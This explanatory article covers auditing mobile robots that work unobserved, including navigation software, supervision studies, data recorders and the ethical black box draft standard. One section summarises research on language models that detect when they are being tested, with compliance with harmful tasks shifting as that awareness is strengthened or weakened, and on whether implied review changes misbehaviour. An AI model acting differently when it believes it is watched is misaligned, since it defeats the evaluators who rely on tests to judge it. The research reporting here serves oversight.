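# Auditing what mobile robots did while unobserved: explanation and accountability

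## Robots that work alone, and the questions people ask afterwards

A mobile robot senses its surroundings and drives itself from one place to another. Ground robots carry medicines through hospitals, move goods around warehouses and deliver groceries along pavements. Many work for hours with no person watching, on site or remotely, which is called unobserved operation. If a delivery goes missing or someone gets hurt during that time, nobody on the staff saw what the robot did, so people rely on an audit. An audit is a later examination, by someone entitled to ask, of what a robot did, why, and whether it should have. The person asking usually turns first to the operator, the organisation that puts the robot to work, such as a hospital. The robot's maker is normally a different company.

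Most of the evidence in an audit concerns movement, so it helps to know how a robot navigates a corridor.

### How a mobile robot finds its way

The current documentation of Nav2, a free navigation package for robots, is a fair guide to how mobile robots find their way. Before a robot starts work, mapping software builds a floor plan of the building from sensor readings, and the robot stores it. The robot then needs to know where it is on that plan. Counting wheel turns and reading motion sensors gives a smooth running estimate, called odometry. Small errors add up, so the software corrects the estimate by comparing laser scanner measurements with the walls on the map. One common method, the particle filter, keeps many guesses about the robot's position, scores each by how well it fits the current readings, drops the poor ones and repeats the process as the robot moves. Any position that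 a robot records is therefore a best estimate and can be wrong.

Obstacles go into a costmap, a grid laid over the floor in which each cell carries a number for how undesirable it is to drive there. Cells that contain a wall cost the most, cells near the wall cost less, and open floor costs nothing. A planner then searches the grid for the cheapest route. In practice, write Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, this is usually the shortest path that does not pass too close to any obstacle. One of Nav2's planners prices each step from cell to cell as

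d × (1 + w × c / c_max)

where d is the length of the step, c is the cost of the cell, c_max is the highest possible cost, and w is a weight that whoever configures the robot can change. Suppose w is 2. A step into a cell at half the maximum cost then costs twice as much as the same step over open floor, and the planner will accept a detour of up to double the length to avoid it. So the distance a robot keeps from a wall depends partly on a number that a person chose, which matters when somebody later asks why it passed so close.

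The planned path is only a guide. A separate program, the controller, turns it into wheel speeds, using a smaller and more up-to-date picture of the space right around the robot. The controller predicts the robot's motion a little way ahead and picks speeds that follow the path without hitting anything. When a robot takes an odd corridor, the cause is usually the planner, while a sudden swerve usually comes from the controller.

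All of this depends on what the sensors pick up. A scanner that sweeps one flat plane misses whatever lies above or below it. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) notes that early museum guide robots could run into such objects because they relied on two-dimensional representations of the world. Depth cameras have reduced this problem. Software also has to interpret readings that the map does not account for. The CoBots, four robots that carried objects and escorted visitors around Carnegie Mellon University, sorted laser readings into three classes: walls already on the map, unmapped things that stayed still, such as furniture, and moving things, such as people. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) reports that with this sorting, the average distance the robots drove between staff interventions rose from 4.79 km to 8.13 km.

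A behaviour tree is a branching program that coordinates these programs, deciding which action the robot tries next and what it does when an action fails. When the robot cannot get any further, the tree starts a series of recovery moves. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* gives the default order. The robot first clears its costmaps, in case the obstacle was a false reading, then makes a quarter turn on the spot, then waits five seconds, then backs up 15 centimetres. After each move that succeeds, it tries to drive on. If it can't, it goes to the next move, repeating the list until it gets through or reaches a limit on retries. Developers can add a message that calls a person to help as a last resort. A blocked doorway may delay the robot for a few seconds, or for several minutes if the moves keep failing.

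Robots routinely make recovery moves. In the 2020 trial, Macenski and colleagues sent two robots round a 300 m circuit of a university building, among students, for a total of 22.8 hours. The robots covered 37.4 miles without a collision and made 168 recovery moves, or about one every eight minutes. Most happened because a crowd left no clear route or because the software's confidence in the robot's position dropped in a long, repetitive corridor. The trial is old and the team capped the speed at 0.45 m/s, so the rate is no guide to how often a modern fleet makes these moves. Still, a robot whose record shows it stopping and turning on the spot in a corridor at night may have been working as designed.

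### Where robots work with nobody watching

Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). These robots do commercial work outside the factory production line, and 117,500 of them were for transport and logistics. The federation counts sales by a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up, so the true total is probably higher. The robots sold do not necessarily work alone. Humanoid models, for instance, often still need a person to drive them remotely.

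Diligent Robotics (2026) has Moxi robots carrying medicines and lab samples in more than 25 US hospitals, and the newest version can run for up to 18 hours a day. All of the safety and driving software is on board, so Moxi can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi. This improves reliability, but it also means that a robot can complete a trip while out of reach of any remote observer.

At the Winter Haven hospitals in the BayCare group, one of two new robots carries specimens to the laboratory round the clock. Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026) describes how staff swipe a badge to load a locked bin and choose a destination, after which the robot uses lifts and badge-controlled doors without help. In a 2025 pilot at another BayCare hospital, the company recorded a 99.8% success rate at 50 deliveries a day. At that rate a delivery fails about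 once every ten days, so even a very reliable robot will regularly give staff a reason to ask what happened.

Six robots in two Moscow hospitals made more than 4,500 deliveries in three months, according to city figures in Москва 24's *Роботы выполнили более 4,5 тыс доставок в больницах Москвы* (2026). They drove over 2,000 km, about 440 m per delivery. All these hospital figures come from companies selling robots or from a city running a pilot. They count deliveries, and it is unknown how many of those trips anyone witnessed.

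Warehouses have the largest fleets. Amazon announced its millionth robot in June 2025, across more than 300 sites. Its fleet ranges from machines that carry shelving to workers, to Proteus, which can drive among people. According to GeekWire's *Amazon's robot workforce hits 1 million*, Proteus is the company's first fully autonomous mobile robot. Starship Technologies (2026) reports more than 3,000 pavement robots and over 10 million deliveries in eight countries. Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in 2026, has deployed more than 2,000 robots in the US.

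Most of these robots are supervised intermittently, by a person who checks on them or is on call only from time to time. They need that help less and less. Starship says that staff interventions per kilometre driven have fallen by about 87%, according to the Swedish news report Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor*. The intervention rate also depends on the building. Veloso found that the CoBots averaged about 20 km between interventions on one floor at Carnegie Mellon and less than 3 km in another part of the campus. Fewer interventions are good for the operator, but they also mean longer stretches that nobody saw.

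### What an audit asks

An early case came from Carnegie Mellon, where the team's robots spent long periods out of sight on other floors. *Complex AI Systems Explain Their Actions* (Marquart, 2016) describes how the researchers began to wonder about the "unaccounted time". Veloso later listed questions people might want to ask a robot, including "Which path did you take?", "What happened by the elevator?" and "Why are you late?"

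These questions cover only facts and reasons. Someone whose ankle the robot bruised also wants to know whether it should have done what it did, and who will answer for it. A full audit has to address all four, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

People who ask what happened want facts such as times, places, speeds and contacts. The main evidence is the log, the time-stamped data a robot records about its sensing, decisions and movements. In the 2020 campus trial, each robot saved a line every second with the time, the distance travelled, its forward and turning speeds, and any recovery move. The robot's data recorder keeps the log for later investigation, like a flight recorder on an aircraft, and is also often called a black box.

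When people ask why a robot did something, they are asking for an explanation, which connects the action to its cause in terms they can follow. A log can provide evidence for an explanation, but it may show that a robot stopped for 40 seconds and contain nothing that accounts for the stop. An explanation can also be convincing but wrong. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the action, not just a plausible reason for it.

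Whether a robot should have done something depends on a standard that data cannot supply, such as a speed limit, a hospital's rule about keeping clear of lift doors, or a safety regulation. The standard has to come from outside the robot, because a robot can follow a bad program perfectly and still do something it should not have done.

Accountability is the duty of a person or organisation to explain and justify conduct to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. The robot has no such duty, and the people and organisations involved may disagree about which of them does. For example, an audit might establish that a robot came too close to someone because the weight in its planner was too low, but not whether the maker shipped the robot with that value or the hospital's contractor changed it.

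### An invented case: the 02:10 delivery

In this invented case, a delivery robot leaves a hospital pharmacy at 02:10:00. Its route is 240 m long and it travels at 0.6 m/s, so the trip should take 400 seconds and the robot is due at 02:16:40. It arrives at 02:25:10, eight and a half minutes late. A visitor says the robot struck her ankle by the lift at about 02:14, but no member of staff saw it.

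Four people now have questions. The nurse who was waiting for the delivery asks why it was late and whether to expect the same tomorrow night. The visitor asks why the robot did not stop for her and who at the hospital will take responsibility. The maintenance engineer asks whether a part is failing or a setting is wrong, because the robot is due out again. The accident investigator asks what happened, second by second, and whether the robot followed the rules that applied to it. The investigator also asks whether anyone could have changed the evidence since, a question the others are unlikely to think of.

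People will also want different amounts of detail. In Marquart's example, a developer expects a long account of a journey, including battery levels, while a passing visitor might only want to know how long it takes to get from one office to another.

The outside facts do little to answer any of these questions. By 02:14 the robot had been travelling for only four minutes, so it cannot have lost more than four minutes by then. If the visitor has the time right, at least four and a half minutes of the delay came at the moment she describes or after it. The robot could have hit her and then stood still, but it could equally have never touched her and got stuck further along. The cause of the collision, if there was one, has to be found in the robot's own record.

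## Why watching live or testing beforehand does not replace an audit

The hospital in the invented case could still need the robot's record even if it paid someone to watch the robot on a screen all night and tested it thoroughly beforehand. Both are worth doing, but the person watching can miss the moment that matters, and a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

### Watching several robots at once

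Remote supervisors mostly either watch camera feeds for long stretches or wait for alerts and look in on the robot that sent one, according to *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026). One person often covers several robots, with the feeds side by side on a single screen.

Fan-out is an estimate of how many machines one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising drones, explains that it depends on activity time, which is how long a machine keeps working usefully before it needs a person again, and interaction time, which is how long the person has to spend on it. In the simplest version, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. If a robot works for 20 minutes on every two minutes of attention, one person can in theory keep ten robots going, with each robot unwatched for 18 minutes out of every 20. A high fan-out keeps the operator's wage bill down, but it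 doesn't measure how much the supervisor sees.

*GURU* (2026) cites field studies for a US military research programme in which one person was able to supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly passed the threshold for overload. On a quiet night shift, the problem is too little to do. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) notes from earlier research that attention drifts during long routine monitoring, and that a rare hazard then demands a sudden effort just when a quick response matters most.

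Even someone watching only one robot may not help much. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run of each tunnel and could step in once, by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The team had planted a failure in each tunnel and considered the right moment to step in to be when the robot had been stuck there for ten seconds.

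The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually because the robot had stopped or come close to a wall. The team then continued the simulation to measure how much tunnel the robot covered after the help. With a novice's help, it did not do significantly better than it did alone. The five experienced participants tended to give the robot time to free itself, and their help produced better results, as did that of the 11 people in the middle group. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experts 6.8, so an operator can't pick good supervisors by asking how confident they feel.

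In one tunnel, the robot ran without serious trouble until late in the run, when it turned into a long tunnel it had already explored instead of a short new one. Only a few participants noticed, and the robot covered more ground there without human help. The study was small and used a simulator, but it suggests that people watching live are good at noticing when a robot stops and much worse at noticing when it keeps moving but does the wrong thing.

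Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help, which would save the supervisor a lot of watching. But a robot can only ask for help with problems its software detects. If the 02:10 robot brushed an ankle below the sweep of its scanner, nothing would have triggered a request.

### One supervisor, four robots, 60 minutes

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge was a US government contest in which robots searched tunnels, caves and mock city spaces for objects such as backpacks and mobile phones. Robots have improved since the final in 2021, but one team published an unusually detailed account of its hour-long run. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how one person supervised four robots, two on wheels and two on legs. The team had kept the fleet small enough for one person to follow.

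The robots drove themselves, apart from their launches and five interventions that took 18 minutes in total. In the longest and most useful intervention, the supervisor spent ten minutes steering one robot by hand through fog that the robot could not plan a route through, and it went on to find six more objects. Biggie and colleagues point out that this was only possible because the other robots were working without supervision. So three of the four robots went more or less unwatched during those ten minutes.

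The course contained 40 objects. The robots got close to 25 of them and the team scored 18. Of the other seven, one was reported at a position too far off to count and six went unreported. Information about three of those six reached the supervisor, who missed it because of the workload. The other three were in places where the robots had no contact with the base.

In the last five minutes, the supervisor went back through archived images and found an object that the software had failed to report and nobody had spotted live. This small audit worked because the robot had sent back images that the supervisor could review.

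### What tests leave out

The same team had tested its robots extensively, with full-scale runs in a mine, a university building and a multi-storey car park, and made few changes before the final. Two of the four robots still dropped out, one from a hardware failure after 37 minutes and the other when it slipped on a slick rock three minutes later. Biggie and colleagues describe these fatal errors as "Poisson distributed", meaning that they happen at random but at a steady average rate. With enough data you can estimate how often such errors will happen, but not when or to which robot.

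Some arithmetic shows how little a clean test proves about rare failures. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 test deliveries and none of them fails. If each trip has a chance p of failing, the chance of a clean run is

(1 − p)^1000

which drops to 5% when p is about 0.003. The hospital can therefore be fairly confident that no more than about three trips in 1,000 will fail. At 50 deliveries a day, three in 1,000 is still about one failure a week. The sum also assumes that the test trips resemble the real ones, and a working building keeps producing combinations that nobody tested, such as a wet floor next to a half-open door with a trolley behind it.

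Better testing can narrow the gap between how a system behaves in tests and how it behaves in use. A recent example comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply, to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the forecast got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the company's older tests on the same categories. But the worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues also warn that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

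A robot maker could similarly test new software by feeding it sensor data from past trips. But this method needs good records, both to build the test and to check its forecast afterwards, so an operator that wants better tests must first record more of what its robots do.

### After the robot has left

One of the legged robots on the underground course walked beneath a trap door 10 minutes and 34 seconds into the run, and 27 seconds later its camera showed the passage closed behind it. Anyone arriving a minute afterwards would have found a blocked corridor and no sign of how the robot had got through. The organisers planned that change, but ordinary buildings change nearly as fast. If a trolley by the lift forced the 02:10 robot towards the visitor, a porter may well have moved it by morning.

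The people involved also forget. Zhou and colleagues studied why supervisors shift their gaze from one robot to another. An eye tracker recorded where participants looked but not why, so the researchers played the video back and asked them. They used only the last five minutes of each session, partly because memories of the earlier parts would have faded. If people need a replay to explain why they looked at a screen a few minutes earlier, a supervisor's memory of one trip out of dozens will be poor evidence a week later.

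Complaints often arrive well after the incident. The visitor might say nothing until the bruise comes up the next day, or might write to the hospital three weeks later after talking to a lawyer. By then, the live watcher's main advantage, being able to stop the robot, no longer helps.

### The case against auditing

Many people would rather spend the money on prevention, because an audit can't undo an injury. The money spent storing and reading logs could buy a second scanner at ankle height, which would protect the next visitor whether or not anyone complained. This argument is very strong for harm that nobody can put right, such as a death, and an operator that kept immaculate logs of a dangerous robot would have its priorities wrong.

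But the hospital has to know what to prevent. If the robot never touched the visitor and lost its eight and a half minutes at a faulty lift door, a second scanner would not fix the problem. After the underground contest, Biggie and colleagues inspected the robot whose hardware had failed and concluded that its computer needed better protection from vibration, which all that testing had not revealed. Prevention also does not help the visitor who is already hurt and wants to know who will be held responsible.

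Another view is that explanations should start before the action. For *Breaching the Future* (2019), Nilsson, Crabtree and colleagues ran two workshops with 32 people, most of them university staff and the rest visitors to a technology festival. They showed slides about Donald, a fictional man whose house runs itself, first in a rosy version and then in a disastrous one. In one scene, to cut his carbon footprint, the house sends his car away for recycling without asking him. Participants wanted to know whose motives were behind this. The researchers conclude that an autonomous system should give its motive before it acts and its reasons while it acts, and that a "bolt-on explanation" afterwards is not enough.

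This is right about any decision that a person could still veto. Donald needed to hear about the car while it was still outside, and even a perfect record of why it went would have helped him little. It is less clear that participants objected to explanations given afterwards. The researchers draw that point from the conversation about the car, where one participant disliked schemes that force the newest product on people. That participant was objecting to the replacement itself, and an earlier explanation would not have answered the objection. The participants were also reacting to imagined houses rather than to machines they had lived with.

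An explanation in advance also needs a listener, and an unobserved corridor has none. Nor can a robot announce a collision that its software did not predict. In a similar case, one of the workshop participants said that people would not want their windows to open while they were out, however hot it was. Someone who is out needs a rule set in advance and a way to check later that the system followed it. Even when a robot tells someone its motive, that person needs a record to check whether it was the real one.

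A more cynical objection is that people use records more to assign blame than to improve safety. The operator or the maker usually holds the log, and each has good reason to search it for someone else's mistakes. Staff who expect this may stop reporting small problems, which are often the most useful to engineers. The log is also lopsided, since it may record every button the supervisor pressed in the last minute but not the manager's decision to give that supervisor twenty robots.

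In the tunnel study, Jiang and colleagues found that experts got better results while stepping in later. But in a log, waiting for a robot to free itself looks the same as not paying attention. If the robot then hits someone, an investigator who knows the outcome could easily blame the supervisor for waiting as a good supervisor would.

Still, people assign blame without records too. They go by whose story sounds more believable, and a visitor with a bruise is in a weak position against a hospital and a robot company. A fuller record can also protect staff. The timeline of the underground run shows that the supervisor who missed three objects had also launched four robots, driven some of them by hand and sorted through a stream of reports, many of which were false alarms. The worry about blame is a good reason to limit who controls the log and how they may use it, and bystanders' privacy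 is a good reason to limit what it contains, but neither is a good reason to have no log.

### Whether robots act differently when nobody is there

Watching a robot in person can change what it does, because its navigation software treats the watcher as an obstacle. The robot may take a wider path or slow down. Biggie and colleagues set their robots' forward speed partly by how close the nearest obstacles were. An inspector who stands beside such a robot's route to check its speed may measure a lower speed than the robot reaches when the corridor is empty.

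A robot may also look clumsier in a busy daytime demonstration than it is at night, since crowds were one of the main causes of recovery moves in the 2020 campus trial. Some robots are designed to change their behaviour when they lose contact with their supervisor. The underground robots would explore for a time the supervisor could set, then turn back towards the base to reconnect and deliver their reports.

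A machine might also behave better because someone is checking on it. Most of the evidence is about language models, and about testing more than being watched. In three openly available models, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025, *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*) located a pattern of internal activity that accompanies reasoning about being tested, then strengthened or weakened it. In one model, weakening the pattern doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. In at least one other, strengthening the pattern raised that rate. So a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use, depending on the model.

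A model may distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones without showing it in its written output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the internal activity of six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that it was treating the prompt as a test.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, came closer to testing whether being watched changes how models behave. They ran 23 models through 11 simulated office tasks, more than 600,000 times in all, and varied 12 features of the situation. Implying in the text that people would review the model's actions had only small effects, and not consistently in the expected direction. Plain instructions and conflicts between the model's goals and those of its users mattered much more. The team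 had adjusted the tasks to provoke misbehaviour, and some models remarked that they were in a test, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that models behave well only while someone is looking.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for robots. The question matters little for most delivery robots, because a planner and behaviour tree like Nav2's cannot represent "this is a test" unless a developer adds that ability. It would matter more for a robot that used a language model to decide what to do.

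The closest robot study, *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), compares a robot tutor designed to adapt its critical feedback when a bystander is near with a version that does not adapt. Of the 20 people who had the adaptive robot, 15 reported a change in its behaviour while it gave feedback, as did 9 of the 20 who had the other version. People's impressions are therefore a poor guide to whether a robot changes its behaviour around them. It would be better to compare logs from the same corridor with and without people in sensor range, which requires the robot to keep recording when nobody is there.

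## What the robot records while nobody is watching

Someone has to choose in advance which data a robot saves, because unsaved readings can't be recovered later. Mobile robots have no agreed equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) recounts that larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958 and that modern ones store more than 1,000 different measurements.

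### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the robot's internal status. They argued that this record would be critical to discovering how and why a robot caused an accident. They call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible for anyone to put a robot to work among people without one.

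Winfield described an early version for the e-puck, a small two-wheeled robot, in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). It logged the robot's type, version and serial number, the values of its two motors, eight infrared distance readings, the battery level and a code for the robot's current action, such as 1 for "stop" or 2 for "turn left". Winfield suggested adding a reason to the code, so that an entry could show that the robot turned left 40 degrees to avoid an obstacle on the right. Without the reason, an investigator would have to work out from the infrared readings why the robot turned.

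The 2022 paper turned the idea into a draft open standard, which anyone may use without a fee. A recorder built to the draft stores one record about the robot, one about the recording itself, and then a long series about what the robot did. The first names the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details. The second gives the number of entries and the dates of the oldest and newest. Each entry in the series has a date and time and can hold:

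- the battery level and Wi-Fi strength
- what each motor was told to do and what it actually did
- touch, infrared, motion and temperature readings
- camera pictures and sound clips
- commands from people and the robot's replies
- a decision code, with a reason if there is one

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot change what the robot does. The researchers admit that this one-way rule conflicts with their hope that a robot could answer "Why did you just do that?" by looking up its own record.

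The draft needs corrections, which Winfield and colleagues invited when they published it as version 0.1. Nearly every field in the running record is optional, so a recorder that stored only the time and a checksum (a short code for detecting accidental damage) would comply. The suggested interval is two seconds for saving motor and short-range sensor values and ten seconds for pictures. A robot moving at 0.6 m/s covers 1.2 m between readings and 6 m between pictures, so the record could easily miss a brief knock. The draft also specifies a 64-bit checksum but gives it an eight-character field, which holds only 32 bits.

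The best test of a recorder in an investigation involved a powered suit for lifting, not a mobile robot. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out two warehouse accidents. In the first, the wearer scuffled with a colleague, who fell. In the second, the suit lost power and the wearer dropped a box on his own face. The recorder saved 12 values once a second. Two volunteer investigators who did not know the script interviewed everyone and then read the data.

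The investigators explained the second accident with high confidence, because every value dropped to zero when the wearer fell. The researchers call this unambiguous evidence of a power failure, which is a little strong, because the suit sent its data to a laptop by Bluetooth and a lost connection might have left a similar trace. For the scuffle, the data showed no arm movement by the suit, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed anyone. But the investigators could not be sure, because a fault had stopped the recorder from capturing the muscle sensors that day. A recorder therefore needs to log its own faults, or an investigator may mistake missing data for evidence that nothing happened.

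### Whether anyone has adopted it

As of December 2026, there is no public sign that any robot maker or standards body has adopted the draft. Its developers wrote for the World Economic Forum (2022) that they wanted the recorder to become standard in robots of all makes. They also presented the draft to UK policy makers at a parliamentary group's roundtable to gather feedback, according to the Responsible Technology Institute's *the open standard on the ethical black box for robots*.

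Standards bodies have not settled what a robot should record. In 2021 the engineering association IEEE published a transparency standard that covers recorders for accident investigators. But *IEEE P7001*, a paper about the draft of that standard, explains that the draft sets only very generic requirements for the recorder, and that no standard yet existed for data recorders in robots generally. ISO, the international standards organisation, had a revision of its safety standard for service robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, in final approval in 2026. Its summary covers physical contact between robots and people but does not mention a recorder, although the full text might.

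A Chinese national committee has given lifelong identity codes to more than 28,000 humanoid robots, according to Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026). The codes would help an investigator establish which robot was in a corridor, but not what it did there.

VentureBeat's *Should self-driving cars come with black box recorders?* (2022) reports that another group of researchers called for a black box in every autonomous system. They expected insurers, courts and customers to push companies to install one without a government mandate. Four years later, that pressure does not seem to have produced a common recorder, and an audit usually depends on whatever the robot's own software can save.

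### What a ROS 2 robot stores

Many mobile robots run on ROS 2, a free framework on which the Nav2 navigation package is built. A ROS 2 robot runs many separate programs, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. One program might publish laser readings that others use to estimate the robot's position and update its costmap. The standard recording tool, rosbag2, saves messages from chosen topics to a file for later playback, as *ros2probe* (2026) describes. Playback can feed the recorded readings into the robot's software as though the sensors were producing them again. If nobody selected a topic before the trip, its messages are not in the file.

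Fernández-Becerra, González-Sanatamarta and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, recorded 15 topics from a mobile robot in a simulated hospital. The table lists the most useful ones. Each storage figure is the message rate multiplied by the message size, both as measured by the team.

| Data | What it contains | Which audit question it helps with | Storage per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
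| Map | The stored floor plan | What happened: where the robot's software placed the walls | 1 MB, saved once |
| Estimated position | The robot's best guess at where it is | What happened: where it was, and when | 7 MB |
| Odometry | Movement measured on board | What happened: whether it really moved, and how fast | 261 MB |
| Velocity commands | The speeds ordered by the controller | Why it slowed or swerved, and whether the ordered speed was within the rules | 10 MB |
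| Planned path | The route, as a series of points | Why it went that way | 12 MB |
| Costmaps | The cost of driving on each patch of floor | Why it avoided something or passed close to it | 1.8 GB |
| Laser scans | Distances to surrounding objects | What was in the way, and whether the robot kept far enough from it | 1.5 GB |
| Behaviour tree status | Which steps ran, succeeded or failed | Why it stopped, turned or waited | 3 MB |
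| Camera images | Raw pictures | What happened: who or what was there | 95 GB |

The data is much more useful in combination. If the controller commanded 0.6 m/s while the odometry shows no movement, something was holding the robot or its motors had cut out. If the controller commanded zero, the software stopped the robot, and the behaviour tree status should show which step the robot had reached. Laser scans also let an investigator check the estimated position against the map.

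This selection has gaps, because the team chose the topics so that it could replay and explain navigation. None of them carries the planner's settings, so the recording would not include the weight that affects how close the robot passes to obstacles, or who set it. The list also leaves out the battery and any touch sensors, both of which the 2022 draft includes.

The robot's computer can also be the problem. *Minimalistic Autonomous Stack for High-Speed Time-Trial Racing* (2025) describes a self-driving racing car with separate scripts that logged processor use, memory, network activity and operating system messages. Without these logs, a delivery robot that pauses because its processor is overloaded might seem to have stopped for no reason.

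A rosbag2 recording normally runs on the robot's own computer, so it adds to that computer's load and is less detached than the one-way recorder that Winfield and Jirotka had in mind. Fernández-Becerra and colleagues measured processor use and lost messages because an overloaded computer can affect both how a robot behaves and what it records.

### How much space the record needs

Cameras account for nearly all of the storage. An uncompressed colour picture of 640 by 480 pixels uses three bytes per pixel, so an hour at 10 pictures per second comes to

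640 × 480 × 3 × 10 × 3,600 ≈ 33 GB

A velocity command consists of six numbers of eight bytes each. At 20 commands per second, an hour comes to

6 × 8 × 20 × 3,600 ≈ 3.5 MB

The pictures need 9,600 times as much space. In the simulated hospital, the camera ran faster, at about 26 pictures per second, and produced 96% of all the data. Everything else came to 3.9 GB an hour. Real sensors can produce more data than the simulated ones. *Boxi* (2025) describes a package of cameras, laser scanners and motion sensors for research robots that recorded about 25 GB in ten minutes.

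If a robot works 18 hours a day and has a 1 TB drive, uncompressed pictures at 10 per second would fill the drive before the end of the second day. The other data in the simulated hospital would take two weeks to fill it. Velocity commands alone would take over 30 years, so no operator can plausibly claim to have lacked the space to keep them.

Ordinary video compression can greatly shrink pictures at the cost of some fine detail, but compressing a whole recording on the robot can be slow. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports that, in tests for a spacecraft experiment, compressing a 5 GB ROS 2 recording to 4 GB took about ten minutes, during which the file was unfinished. It also warns that an interrupted recording can leave data that is difficult to recover. The team turned compression off while recording and compressed the files later. An operator that wants evidence of a power failure should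 probably do the same.

Long recordings can also become corrupted or use up the robot's memory, according to *AgiPIX* (2026), a paper on indoor inspection drones. Its remedy is to limit memory use and record in segments. If one segment is damaged, the rest of the night's recording may survive.

### Recording only when something happens

Triggered recording saves space by keeping only the data around an event. The robot holds the last minute or so of data in temporary memory, constantly overwriting it, and saves it permanently when an event such as a bumper contact, an emergency stop or a recovery move triggers the recorder.

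If each trigger saves pictures from 60 seconds before the event to 30 seconds after it, each recording takes about 0.8 GB at the rate above. The robots in the 2020 campus trial made about seven recovery moves an hour, so even if every move triggered a recording, the pictures would take about 6 GB an hour instead of 33.

A triggered recorder saves only the events its trigger detects. If the robot's sensors missed the visitor's ankle, a recorder triggered by bumps would save nothing, and the missing file would wrongly look like evidence that there was no collision. The cause may also have started before the saved minute, as when a robot takes a wrong turn and gets stuck five minutes later. And without a record of ordinary trips, nobody can tell whether the robot always passes the lift at that distance.

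A sparse record can leave the cause of a failure unexplained. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple event recorders in some driverless cars that crashed showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

The best compromise is to record pictures only when an event triggers them and to record everything else continuously. The behaviour tree status takes 3 MB an hour and is usually the quickest way to find out why a robot stopped. There is also room for some pictures at regular intervals, since one uncompressed picture every ten seconds, as in the 2022 draft, takes about 0.3 GB an hour.

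### When a learned model chooses the actions

With a conventional planner, an engineer who has the map, the costs and the settings can recalculate the route and see why the planner chose it. Some newer robots instead use a learned model, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set by training on examples. An engineer can't tell from those numbers why the robot made a decision. The most practical way to examine a decision is often to run the same model again on the same data, so the recorder has to save what this requires.

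The record first needs the exact version of the model, because the maker may update a model overnight and a cloud provider may withdraw an old version. Several companies may be involved. 陈, 原 and 李 (2026), three lawyers writing about robots in China, point out that the model company may not know what the robot physically did, while the robot's maker may be unable to explain a model update. If the companies' versions, permissions and logs don't match after an incident, the facts become very hard to reconstruct.

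The recorder also needs to store the model's inputs as the model received them, including any written instructions. A model often works from a smaller or cropped version of the camera picture, so an object that is easy to see in the original may have been a few pixels wide, or missing, in the model's version. These inputs need not take much space. For a model that chooses an action twice a second from a 224 by 224 pixel colour picture, they take about 1.1 GB an hour.

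The record should contain the model's output and, separately, the command that reached the motors. Many robots have a safety program in between that can slow or stop them. Without both records, an investigator can't tell whether the model or the safety program stopped the robot. If the model picks partly at random among likely actions, the recorder should also save the random seed, the starting number that lets an engineer reproduce the same picks.

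Some models also give a confidence figure for each choice, but a choice marked 90% is not necessarily 90% likely to be right. With a few hundred logged decisions, an engineer can check how often the choices marked 90% turned out well. If only 60% of them did, a rule that lets the robot proceed without help above 80% confidence is unsafe, and whoever set the rule should have to explain it.

The 2022 draft has fields for written instructions and motor commands, but none for the model's version, confidence or random seed. Its decision code field could hold the model's output, and makers can add their own fields.

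### Patients and passers-by

Learned models make the privacy problem worse because the camera pictures become part of the evidence for why the robot acted. In a hospital, those pictures may show a patient on a trolley, a visitor crying outside a ward or a screen with someone's test results. The draft's sound clips could include a doctor giving a diagnosis. Even without pictures, a log of which nurse unlocked the robot, and when, records part of what that nurse did during the night shift.

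The developers of the ethical black box wrote for the World Economic Forum that it should store all the information a robot acts on, including voices and images. The researchers quoted by VentureBeat want companies to publish their black box data so that independent analysts can study it. Publishing motor speeds and decision codes is reasonable, but publishing a hospital robot's pictures would be indefensible. Winfield notes in Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022) that the draft covers only the data and its format. It therefore does not settle who may look at the pictures or for how long.

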